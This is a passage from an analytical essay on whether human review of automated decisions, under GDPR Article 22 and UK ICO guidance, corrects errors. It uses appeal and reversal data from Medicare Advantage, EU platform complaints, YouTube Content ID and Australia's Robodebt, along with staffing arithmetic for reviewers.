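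The reviewer may also perform differently when someone contests a refusal, because that person can point to the wrong entry or send a document the software never had. Most people in the studies Green cites had no such help, because they were deciding whether to follow a recommendation that nobody had yet contested. The inequality also counts every error equally. A legislator who thinks leaving a family without housing is worse than housing one that doesn't qualify could accept a reviewer who adds somewhat more errors than she corrects.

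Huq also argues that a reviewer has little to add when the law settles a decision by fixed rules. If a benefit depends on a closed list of facts, a claimant's other reasons are irrelevant. That is true of a claimant who asks for an exception, but it doesn't apply to Taylor's problem, because even the strictest rule gives the wrong answer if a fact in the record is false.

### Approval before use

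Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a written justification and have it approved before using an algorithm in important decisions.

The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, he asks how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm may decide mostly or entirely alone. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

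An agency that plans to have staff oversee the algorithm would also need evidence that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then experiments with the officials who would do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

The public, or a body answerable to it, would then decide whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model for local government is a 2018 surveillance ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he proposes the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how it has responded to them. This gives the public less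 power than the Cambridge model, because the agency still makes the decision.

Green would presume that oversight doesn't work until an agency proves otherwise. That may be difficult even for an agency with good reviewers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes the more modest standard of checking whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their employer to judge independently. It also recommends minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. Reviewers could still make poor decisions under these conditions, but an agency that met them could at least rule out the arrangements most likely to fail.

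Institutional oversight also leaves individual errors uncorrected, and better testing can't solve this. Suppose a council approves benefits software that decides 99 claims in 100 correctly. If the software handles 50,000 claims a year, 500 people will receive a wrong decision despite the council's approval. Monitoring might reveal a pattern in the errors and lead to better software next year, but someone still has to reopen this year's files to correct the decisions already made.

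Huq answers that a mistaken decision isn't necessarily a legal or moral wrong, and that it matters more whether the system as a whole was flawed. He observes that criminal trials also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But courts also let convicted people appeal. A benefits agency could likewise accept that its software will make mistakes and still correct those that claimants bring to it.

Even some severe critics of the right in Article 22 would keep people involved after a decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right "has failed on all counts", including accuracy and dignity. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement before, after and "above" the loop.

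Critics of human review disagree most about what should happen to the software. Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The machine decision would have to meet legal standards of fairness, privacy and equality, and people could enforce the right in court. He would still exclude machines from decisions that require ethical judgement. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who reviewed Huq's article in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), expects that people may one day demand a right to be judged by machines, at least where machines decide better.

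Green's answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight" and let algorithms operate alone, although he would allow this where the algorithms are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. His argument therefore offers little support to the British taskforce that wanted to drop Article 22. Under Green's scheme, an agency that couldn't show that its reviewers were effective would have to prove that its software was fit to decide without them, or return to human decision-making.

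## The case that review works when it is properly provided

Defenders of human review accept much of Green's evidence but argue that most of the recorded failures happened because the reviewers lacked time, authority, information or training, which the controller could have supplied. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how the EU's own institutions use personal data, describes several such cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

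In Poland, an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers at the employment offices could override it, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with their tax records, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Many of the staff assigned to check the notices didn't do so properly, because managers had set targets for volume rather than accuracy.

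These cases weaken the argument that people can't check software, because the staff never had a fair chance to try. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides will follow the algorithm however good her judgement is. But the cases don't prove that better-equipped staff would have caught the mistakes.

### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

In its draft of March 2026, the ICO sets out what proper provision would involve. A controller must offer a review that could change the decision, while most of the other criteria are things it "should" do. At the loan applicant's bank, the reviewing officer should understand the scoring software's outputs, limitations and risks, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result. The bank should give her all the relevant data and original facts that the software used, require her to consider them alongside anything the applicant sends in,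 and keep a record of how she reviewed the case. Her training should cover bias and discrimination.

When the bank refuses an application, it must also explain how it reached that particular decision and how the applicant can challenge it. For a loan, the ICO suggests that she might need to know what data the software processed, what period they covered and which risk factors it identified. If she learns that the software counted a debt she has already repaid, she can send the reviewer proof, which she would not know to do if the bank told her only that her score was too low.

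The bank should analyse the results of the reviews. The ICO warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the software may need fixing. A high reversal rate may therefore mean both that the reviewers are doing their job and that the bank is wrongly refusing too many people.

These criteria cover authority, information and training, but they don't set a minimum time per case. A bank could train its officers well, give them full files and still expect each to clear 80 cases a day.

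Employers' own accounts don't reliably show whether they meet such standards. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that 84 per cent of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs and 2 per cent report no oversight. But Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the human review many recruiters claimed to include was "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied".

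Courts may look for evidence of particular controls. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian ruling on whether decisions were solely automated. The court gave weight to training advisers to make independent assessments, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping, discussion with the people affected and a right to independent review. Such controls are good evidence that people took part in the decisions, but weaker evidence that those people caught mistakes.

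Neither the ICO's final guidance nor its statutory code had appeared by mid-November 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter expected the guidance that summer and the code in 2027 (*UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still included an article on what to expect from the code. According to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), the ICO was also collecting evidence on AI agents for the code until 20 November.

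The code will matter more than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter explain. If the code includes the draft criteria, a refused applicant could cite them against a bank that gave her a cursory review.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS lists 12 assumptions that lead organisations to set up oversight badly. Two concern the technology. Organisations assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. For example, benefits software could alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with what she declared, but only if somebody has built it to do so.

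Seven assumptions concern how people and software work together. They include the beliefs that a supervisor's presence stops a decision from being automated, that staff feel free to disagree, that explanations make checking easier, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, can do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning they want to protect the people affected.

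The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs a means of overriding the system, the information to evaluate its output, the freedom to depart from that output, and suitable intentions. A bank can supply the first two with better screens and fuller files. It can supply the third only if officers aren't penalized for overriding software that later turns out to have been right.

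Ensuring that reviewers have the right intentions is harder. The EDPS cites research in which staff in lending and human resources tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Giving a loan officer another 20 minutes per file won't help a refused applicant much if the officer thinks the job is to protect the bank from bad loans.

The EDPS recommends stable jobs, enough time for each review, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. An organisation can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, or have a second person check important decisions. Airport security software inserts fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and show them what they missed. A bank could similarly include refusals it knows are wrong among the files an officer reviews.

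Poor provision plausibly accounts for many failures of review, but some of the EDPS's own evidence suggests that better provision would not prevent all of them. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients, and made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A defender of review can answer that the clinicians had the wrong kind of information, but it is harder to say what the experienced radiologists lacked.

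The EDPS also doesn't think that good reviewers justify every system. It would reject emotion recognition in recruitment outright, and it wants public evaluation and approval before organisations use systems. Its position is close to Green's, though the EDPS concentrates on how to make oversight succeed. Like most of Green's evidence, its analysis concerns human involvement, so the reviewers it describes don't have an applicant's objections to consider.

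### Making the controller prove it

Better working conditions cost money, and a controller may not provide them unless it has to show results. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) therefore propose treating human intervention as part of the organisation's accountability as well as a right of the individual. They trace this idea to the drafting of the EU's 1995 data protection directive. In 1992 the European Commission worried that decision-makers might give too much weight to seemingly objective software and so abdicate their responsibilities.

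Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before it begins systematic profiling that leads to significant decisions about people. The requirement applies whether or not a person takes part in those decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that the controller should use the assessment to record who intervenes and at what stage, and to show that the intervention makes the decisions fairer or more accurate. The controller should then keep the assessment up to date while the system is in use.

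They reject judging reviewers one decision at a time. If an officer confirms a single refusal, nobody can tell whether she considered it carefully or just followed the software. Her record over hundreds of files reveals more, especially if the bank knows from other evidence that some of the refusals were wrong.

If the assessment finds that officers routinely apply the software's output, the bank must try another way of dividing the work between officers and software. If nothing makes the officers' part meaningful, the bank must stop making decisions this way unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Lazcoz and de Hert hold that even under an exception, the human intervention the bank offers on request must be meaningful. On their reading, a controller can't cite ineffective reviewers as an excuse for its system, because it may lose the right to use the system if its reviewers are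 ineffective.

The weakness of this scheme is that the controller assesses its own work, and a regulator may never ask to see the result. The threat is also smaller in the UK, where a bank can now usually keep automating its decisions even if its officers rubber-stamp refusals. Shoosmiths conclude that controllers have lost much of their incentive to involve a person before the decision, except where they use sensitive data.

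American proposals had concentrated on audits and impact assessments by organisations. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that these aren't enough and that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. The paper models this right on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property, but would extend it to private companies.

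Kaminski and Urban examine four existing schemes that require private companies to respond to challenges from individuals: the GDPR's right to contest, the American rules on disputed credit card charges, the American procedure for removing copyright-infringing material from websites, and the EU's "right to be forgotten". These schemes are strong evidence that companies can run an appeals process, though they don't prove that the companies judge disputes well. They concede that nobody knows how far such challenges would reduce the savings from automation.

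The two proposals complement each other. An impact assessment can reveal that officers agree with the software 99 times in 100, which no single applicant could discover. But an assessment of thousands of decisions would probably miss that the bank has confused one applicant with someone of the same name, which she can point out herself.

### Being heard

Reducing errors is the most obvious reason for review, but Kaminski and Urban's appeal to due process suggests another. People have an interest in putting their case to someone who can change the outcome, even if the outcome stays the same. Lazcoz and de Hert report that when the Commission proposed the European rule in 1990, it wanted to protect a person's interest "in participating in the making of decisions" that are important to her.

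Suppose 100 refused applicants ask the bank for a review. The officer reads what each of them has sent, then reverses six wrong refusals and six correct ones. The number of errors hasn't changed, so the bank can't justify continuing the reviews on grounds of accuracy. But 100 people have put their case to someone who considered it and could have decided in their favour. A legislator who values this could keep the right to review despite evidence that reviewers are, on average, no more accurate than the software.

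The argument for review could still fail if the evidence were worse. If the officer overturned two refusals correctly and 30 wrongly, the bank would be lending to many people who couldn't repay, and some of them would be worse off because of the review.

If the officer approves every refusal without considering the applicants' letters, the argument from being heard fails, because the applicants had no part in the decision. They may be worse off than if the bank had openly refused to review their cases, since they spent up to a month waiting when they could have complained to the regulator or tried another lender. A reversal rate of zero doesn't prove that the officer ignored the letters, because the software may have been right in all 100 cases. The bank would need her notes, or her results on planted errors, to find out.

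Letting applicants be heard is a much stronger reason for human intervention than for human involvement. An officer who checks a file before the refusal goes out may prevent a mistake, but the applicant usually doesn't know about the officer and can't tell her anything.

The need for a human listener is also less clear than it used to be, because software can now read an applicant's letter, reply to it and reverse the refusal. If influence over the outcome is all that matters, an automated review with the power to change the decision might be enough. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give two reasons for wanting a person. One is empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that he is caring for his siblings, and extends his deadlines instead of applying the usual standard. The other is responsibility, because the law can hold people liable for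 a decision but not AI systems.

Empathy is the better reason for human review where the reviewer has discretion, as the teacher does and a loan officer sometimes does. It matters less where fixed rules settle the decision. Liability is a weak reason, because the bank is responsible for the refusal whoever reads the letter. Many people do seem to want a person involved. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91 per cent of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human input. That concern is a reason to offer human review, but it can also tempt organisations to offer reviews that reassure people without reconsidering the decision.

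### If the controller won't pay

Defenders of human review face the hard question of what should happen when proper review costs more than a controller will pay. Suppose each review costs a bank £25 and the software refuses 30 per cent of applicants. If 2 per cent of those refused ask for a review, the cost is 15p per application, which hardly any lender would notice. If half of them ask, the cost is £3.75 per application, which could exceed the profit on a small loan.

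The easiest response is to spend less time on each review, and a controller may do this without announcing it. But an officer with two minutes per file will approve nearly everything, which removes both reasons for having her. Another response is to keep proper review for valued customers. Levesque (2024) calls this arrangement "analog privilege" and finds it in online content moderation, where most users get bulk automated decisions and a few get human review. Controllers can afford it because it leaves out the people with the least influence. Checking a sample of refusals is fairer and may reveal patterns of error, but the EDPS points out that it offers no redress to people whose cases aren't selected.

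A controller can sometimes make proper review cheaper. The EDPS favours simple models for decisions such as credit scoring, because a reviewer can follow their reasoning. They may be less accurate than complex ones, so a bank that saves money on reviews could lose some on loans. One successful challenge can also expose a fault that affects many people, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that this can save money in the long run. If the software misreads payslips from one employer, the bank can correct the fault and reassess all that employer's workers without waiting for each to ask. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which could replace thousands of separate requests about a shared problem.

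If review is still too expensive, defenders of review can most consistently answer that the controller should automate fewer decisions. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu, who reads Article 22(3) as requiring controllers either to make automated decisions contestable or to stop making them. A controller that ignores this duty may be fined, in the UK up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with automated decisions under Article 22. Such fines deter a controller only if it expects the regulator to investigate.

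The bank could automate fewer decisions without returning to a fully manual process. The software could approve loans, and officers could decide the 3,000 applications a month that it would have refused. At half an hour each, this would take 1,500 hours, or ten officers, compared with 5,000 hours if officers decided every application. The bank would keep 70 per cent of the staff time that automation saved, and nobody would receive an automated refusal as long as the officers really made the decisions.

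Automating fewer decisions is a much harder answer for a benefits agency with a backlog. If it can't afford to review contested refusals, it can't afford to have staff decide every doubtful claim either, and people would wait longer for money they need. Defenders of human review have to say who should pay for the reviewers, or accept that some claimants will wait so that a person can consider other claimants' cases.

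## How many people ask for review and what it takes to answer them

Whether a controller can provide proper review depends largely on how many people ask for it. Suppose a company makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a month and 5 per cent of them, or 50,000, are adverse. If people contest 2 per cent of the adverse decisions, the company has 1,000 cases to review. At 45 minutes each, they take 750 hours. A reviewer who can spend 120 hours a month on reviews can finish 160 cases, so the company needs about six reviewers. If people contest 20 per cent, it needs about 63.

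Dividing the earlier formula for monthly review hours by *h*, the hours that each reviewer has in a month, gives the number of reviewers:

*N* × *a* × *q* × *t* / *h*

The company has to hire people before it finds out the request rate, *q*.

### Waiting times and surges

A request rate of 2 per cent requires 6.25 reviewers. Six would be too few, because they finish 960 cases a month and the backlog would grow by 40 people every month. Seven can finish 1,120, but people will still wait because requests don't arrive at even intervals.

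The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random around a steady average, and reviews that vary in length. If *r* is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, the average wait before a review begins is *r*/(1 − *r*) times the average length of a review. That is four times the average length at 80 per cent of capacity and 19 times at 95 per cent. At 80 per cent the reviewer has a fifth of her hours free to clear a backlog, but at 95 per cent she has only a twentieth, so one bad day can delay people for weeks.

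At 45 minutes each, nineteen review times come to about 14 hours of work, or two to three days of a reviewer's month, which is well inside the UK's one-month deadline. Cases are handled sooner still when several reviewers share one queue, because each case goes to whoever is free first. Ordinary unevenness in the workload will therefore rarely make a company miss the deadline, as long as it has slightly more staff than it needs on average.

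A brief surge in requests can create a backlog that takes years to clear. Suppose a company employs eight reviewers, who can finish 1,280 cases a month, and a software fault raises the request rate from 2 to 20 per cent for one month. The reviewers receive 10,000 requests and end the month with 8,720 unanswered. When the rate returns to normal, they can handle only 280 extra cases a month, so clearing the backlog takes about 31 months.

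The company could meet the deadline with temporary staff. Because it has a month to answer each request, it can spread the work over two months and would need about 32 reviewers instead of 63. That is still four times its usual number, and finding and training 24 more people in a few days would be difficult unless the company already had suitable staff in other jobs.

### The spread of automated decisions

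The number of people who could ask for review is hard to estimate even in the UK, where the regulator, the ICO, has tried to measure automation. It reports that 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10 per cent of large firms, which make decisions about far more people. Public bodies had listed more than 100 algorithmic tools on a government register by November 2025, including some that score Universal Credit claims for risk.

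In finance, 75 per cent of firms used AI in 2024, and 55 per cent of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making. Only 2 per cent of these automated uses were fully autonomous. If staff approve decisions without properly reviewing them in some of the other 98 per cent, many more people have a right to human intervention than those affected by the fully autonomous uses.

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish how many people ask for human intervention, but health insurers in the United States and large online platforms in the EU must publish figures on challenges to their decisions. These figures show how often people contest a refusal when offered a way to do so, though they don't measure requests under the GDPR.

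### Refusals of medical care

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans under Medicare, the American public programme mostly for people over 65. For many expensive services, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers every such request. Insurers use AI to review some of these requests, but people make many of the decisions, so the figures cover refusals in general, not just automated ones.

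Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, or roughly 470,000. The insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered, or roughly 380,000.

Reviewing 470,000 appeals at 45 minutes each would occupy about 245 reviewers for a year, across insurers that cover 33 million people. Reviewing medical records properly may well take longer, but even at three hours per appeal the insurers would need only about 1,000 reviewers between them. Much of the work may also be avoidable, since approving the reversed cases at the start would have left about 90,000 appeals to consider. However, KFF cautions that some of the original requests may have lacked the right documents, in which case the insurer couldn't have approved them without asking for more.

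An insurer couldn't safely plan its staffing around the average. The share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health, and the overall share had risen since 2019, when it was 7.5 per cent. Reversal rates ranged from 51.0 per cent at Kaiser to 95.5 per cent at Centene.

People also appeal against some refusals more often than others. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. It found that 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of these requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed.

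KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which has the newest figures, found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed in 2025. This doesn't prove that reversals have become rarer since 2024, because the 2024 figure covered all insurers and included urgent cases. The new figures are also less useful for counting appeals, because the rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals.

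Reversal rates were lower in two other programmes, at 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. KFF reports the inspector general's suggestion that this makes insurers examine the first appeal more carefully. If so, the number of appeals an insurer can handle in a month depends partly on whether an independent reviewer will check its decisions.

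### Complaints to online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, lets users complain when a platform removes a post, closes an account or otherwise restricts them. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means. Complaints under the DSA are therefore evidence of what happens when the law requires human review at very high volume.

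The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 per cent of them. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose outcomes.

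The request rate is harder to work out. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected 630 million records of moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms had filed for the same half-year. Four of the eight, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, decided about 37.7 million complaints. That suggests a request rate of around 6 per cent, but the estimate is rough. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in every platform's data, and some platforms' reports conflicted with their records in the public database.

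In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU, 81 per cent of them automatically (Meta, 2025). Users made 2.25 million complaints about removals, equal to roughly 9.5 per cent of the number of removals, and Facebook restored the content in 35 per cent of these cases. The percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals. Facebook also closed 108.7 million accounts, and users contested about 3.5 per cent of the closures.

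The platforms received 45 million complaints in six months. Spending 45 minutes on each would take about 47,000 people doing nothing else, and spending two minutes on each would take about 2,100. Platforms can answer this many people only if each review is very short or software does most of the reviewing before a person takes part. For Facebook and Instagram together, the median time from complaint to decision was 0.9 hours, including any waiting, so the typical user faces almost no queue.

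A large staff can also be short of reviewers for some cases, because not every reviewer can handle every case. Meta listed 635 German-speaking reviewers for Facebook and Instagram, but only three for Estonian and one for Maltese. These reviewers do other moderation work besides answering complaints, and a separate global team handles images and other content that doesn't require a particular language. Complaints about Maltese text therefore go into what is nearly a single-reviewer queue, with no capacity when that reviewer is on holiday.

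### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files supplied by copyright owners and makes a claim automatically when it finds a match. The owner can then block the video or take its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.84 million claims, or 0.51 per cent of the total, and won 67.42 per cent of the disputes.

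Many of those wins involved no human review. According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, the company or person who made the claim decides whether to release it, and the uploader wins automatically if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. Google does not separate claims released after somebody looked at the video from claims that expired, so the 67 per cent is poor evidence about the quality of review. Letting the person who disputes a decision win by default is one way to deal with limited reviewer capacity, but a bank could hardly do the same for loans.

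How often people object varies far more across these systems than the 2 per cent in the staffing example suggests.

| Decision | Number | Share contested | Share of contested decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 (KFF) | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals of nursing care, 19 insurers, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% of requests | 18% | 95% |
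| Facebook content removals, EU, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 23.8 million | about 9.5% | about 35% |
| Facebook account closures, EU, first half of 2025 (Meta) | 108.7 million | about 3.5% | about 23% |
| YouTube Content ID claims, 2025 (TorrentFreak) | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67.4% |

A review request rate of 2 per cent is probably too low to assume when hiring reviewers for decisions about people's health. A rate of 20 per cent is near the top of the range, though some kinds of decision exceed it. For example, Facebook users contested about 23 per cent of removals for bullying and harassment.

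### Why most people don't ask

The simplest explanation for a low request rate is that most people accept the decision. Facebook users contested fewer than 4 per cent of removals for spam, and professional spammers have little reason to appeal. Many closed accounts are presumably fake, which would also keep requests low. If a lender's software refuses only people who clearly can't repay, few of them may ask for a review.

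People ask for review only if they know they can, disagree with the decision and think the effort worthwhile. Suppose half of refused applicants know about the right to review, a fifth of those disagree with the decision, and a fifth of those who disagree ask for review. The request rate is then 2 per cent. If the company tells every applicant about the right and the other proportions stay the same, the rate doubles to 4 per cent, although the decisions are no worse.

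The ICO says people in the UK often don't know that an organisation has used an automated decision, what data it relied on or how it reached the result. Awareness is a problem even where the law has created a new route for complaints. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. It wants platforms to tell users about this option on a dedicated help page and during the platforms' own appeals process, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to such bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 per cent of the disputes they decided.

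YouTube's figures for late 2023 suggest that effort and risk matter too. Claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed against only 6 per cent of those rejections, even though they already knew how to object. More than half of all appeals succeeded. Some uploaders who didn't appeal may have realised that the claimant was right. Others may have been afraid to appeal, because a failed appeal can lead to the removal of the video and a copyright strike against them.

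A platform can also reduce requests through the design of its complaint form or by punishing people who complain too much. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta makes it difficult for users to explain why they disagree with a decision. Meta denies breaking the law. Maynard finds that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times for repeatedly making manifestly unfounded complaints, and that YouTube made 1.52 million of these suspensions. YouTube decided 7 million complaints in the same period. It may receive an exceptional number of unfounded complaints, but suspending users this often could also discourage people with good ones.

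The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of mistakes if many people with good grounds don't ask. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals in 2024, or about 9 per cent of all refusals, whether appealed or not. If people had appealed every refusal, and the rest had been as weak as the ones they did contest, the insurers would have reversed about 3.3 million. The number of refusals that wouldn't survive an appeal probably lies between these figures, and appeals data alone can't narrow the range. HHS OIG said that the very high reversal rate for nursing-care refusals raised concerns about those that nobody had appealed.

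### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced a surge in automated decisions but few formal complaints. It checked welfare recipients' declared earnings against tax records that gave income for a whole year, and the software often spread that income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing.

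The government had compared these records before, but staff examined only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, ask employers for details of the recipient's pay. The online system removed most of this work. According to Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, the main saving came from making recipients supply the information instead of having the department request it from employers.

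Bushell-Embling (2017) reports in *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* that by early 2017 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week, up from 20,000 cases a year. The reported error rate was 20 per cent, or about 4,000 wrong notices a week. At the old pace, staff could examine about 385 files a week. Even if only the people with wrong notices had asked for a proper check, the department would have needed more than ten times its former capacity.

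Relatively few people took their objections to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about government departments. An answer published by the Parliament of Australia lists 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017. Even if notices went out at 20,000 a week for only ten weeks of that period, that is fewer than two complaints per 1,000 notices. Many more people presumably argued with the department directly, and the ombudsman's figure leaves out those objections. Anyone who judged the scheme by that figure alone would have thought it was working well.

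The Commonwealth Ombudsman found problems with the online system and with how the department communicated with recipients and its own staff. In *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017), the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, said these problems had affected the quality of decisions and that better planning and testing could have reduced many of them. The office also said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But this gave little assurance, because the department had stopped collecting the information from employers that would have exposed the errors.

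The Robodebt scheme continued for years. A public inquiry heard from 115 witnesses, and the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and quotes a minister, Bill Shorten, who put the number of victims at 433,000.

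Robodebt's costs suggest that human review is possible at scale, although the scheme is sometimes used as an example of the opposite. Spending a full working day on the case of each of the 433,000 people would have occupied about 2,250 reviewers for a year. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the scheme's cost to government agencies alone at A$971 million, not counting the later settlement with its victims. The government could have paid each reviewer more than A$400,000 for the year and still spent less. Paying them would have reduced the A$1.5 billion that the package containing the scheme was meant to save over five years, but most of that saving never appeared.

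Checking every file would still have been a wasteful way to find a fault the cases shared. Reviewers could have examined a few hundred files properly and found that averaging produced false debts, and the department could then have stopped using averaging.

### Requests written by AI

If effort keeps many people from asking for review, a chatbot that drafts an appeal in a few seconds could raise the request rate even if the decisions stayed the same. Figures from other kinds of paperwork suggest the increase could be large. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on more than two million scientific preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 per cent. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

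Fully automated requests can grow faster still. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, largely because of automated senders. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never listed. Google can use software to handle such requests, but a bank that is required to give an applicant human intervention needs a person to do it.

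These parallels may exaggerate what will happen to appeals. A refused borrower has only one refusal to contest and has to want the loan enough to pursue it, whereas a scientist can always write another paper. But appeals could become longer as well as more numerous. If chatbots doubled the request rate in the staffing example and made each review take 50% longer, the workload would triple, and the number of reviewers needed would rise from about six to about 19. A well-organised letter with the right documents attached might instead save the reviewer time.

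Naito argues that hiring can't keep up if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year. At 30 per cent annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays a backlog by only 2.6 years. The mathematics is right, but Naito applies it to fields such as patents and scientific publishing, where anyone can submit as much as they like. Requests for review have a ceiling, because only people with an adverse decision can make them. In the staffing example, if all 50,000 people refused each month asked for review, the company would need about 313 reviewers, which would be expensive for a company used to employing six. The ceiling rises only if the company refuses more people, although repeated requests about the same refusal could exceed it.

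## How much time reviewers have for each decision

An organisation with too many cases for its reviewers can still clear them all by spending less time on each. Few organisations publish how long their reviewers take. The best-known figures come from internal records of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, whose doctors had to sign certain refusals before the company issued them. These figures therefore concern human involvement in the original decision, not review at a patient's request.

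### How Cigna's doctors refused claims in batches

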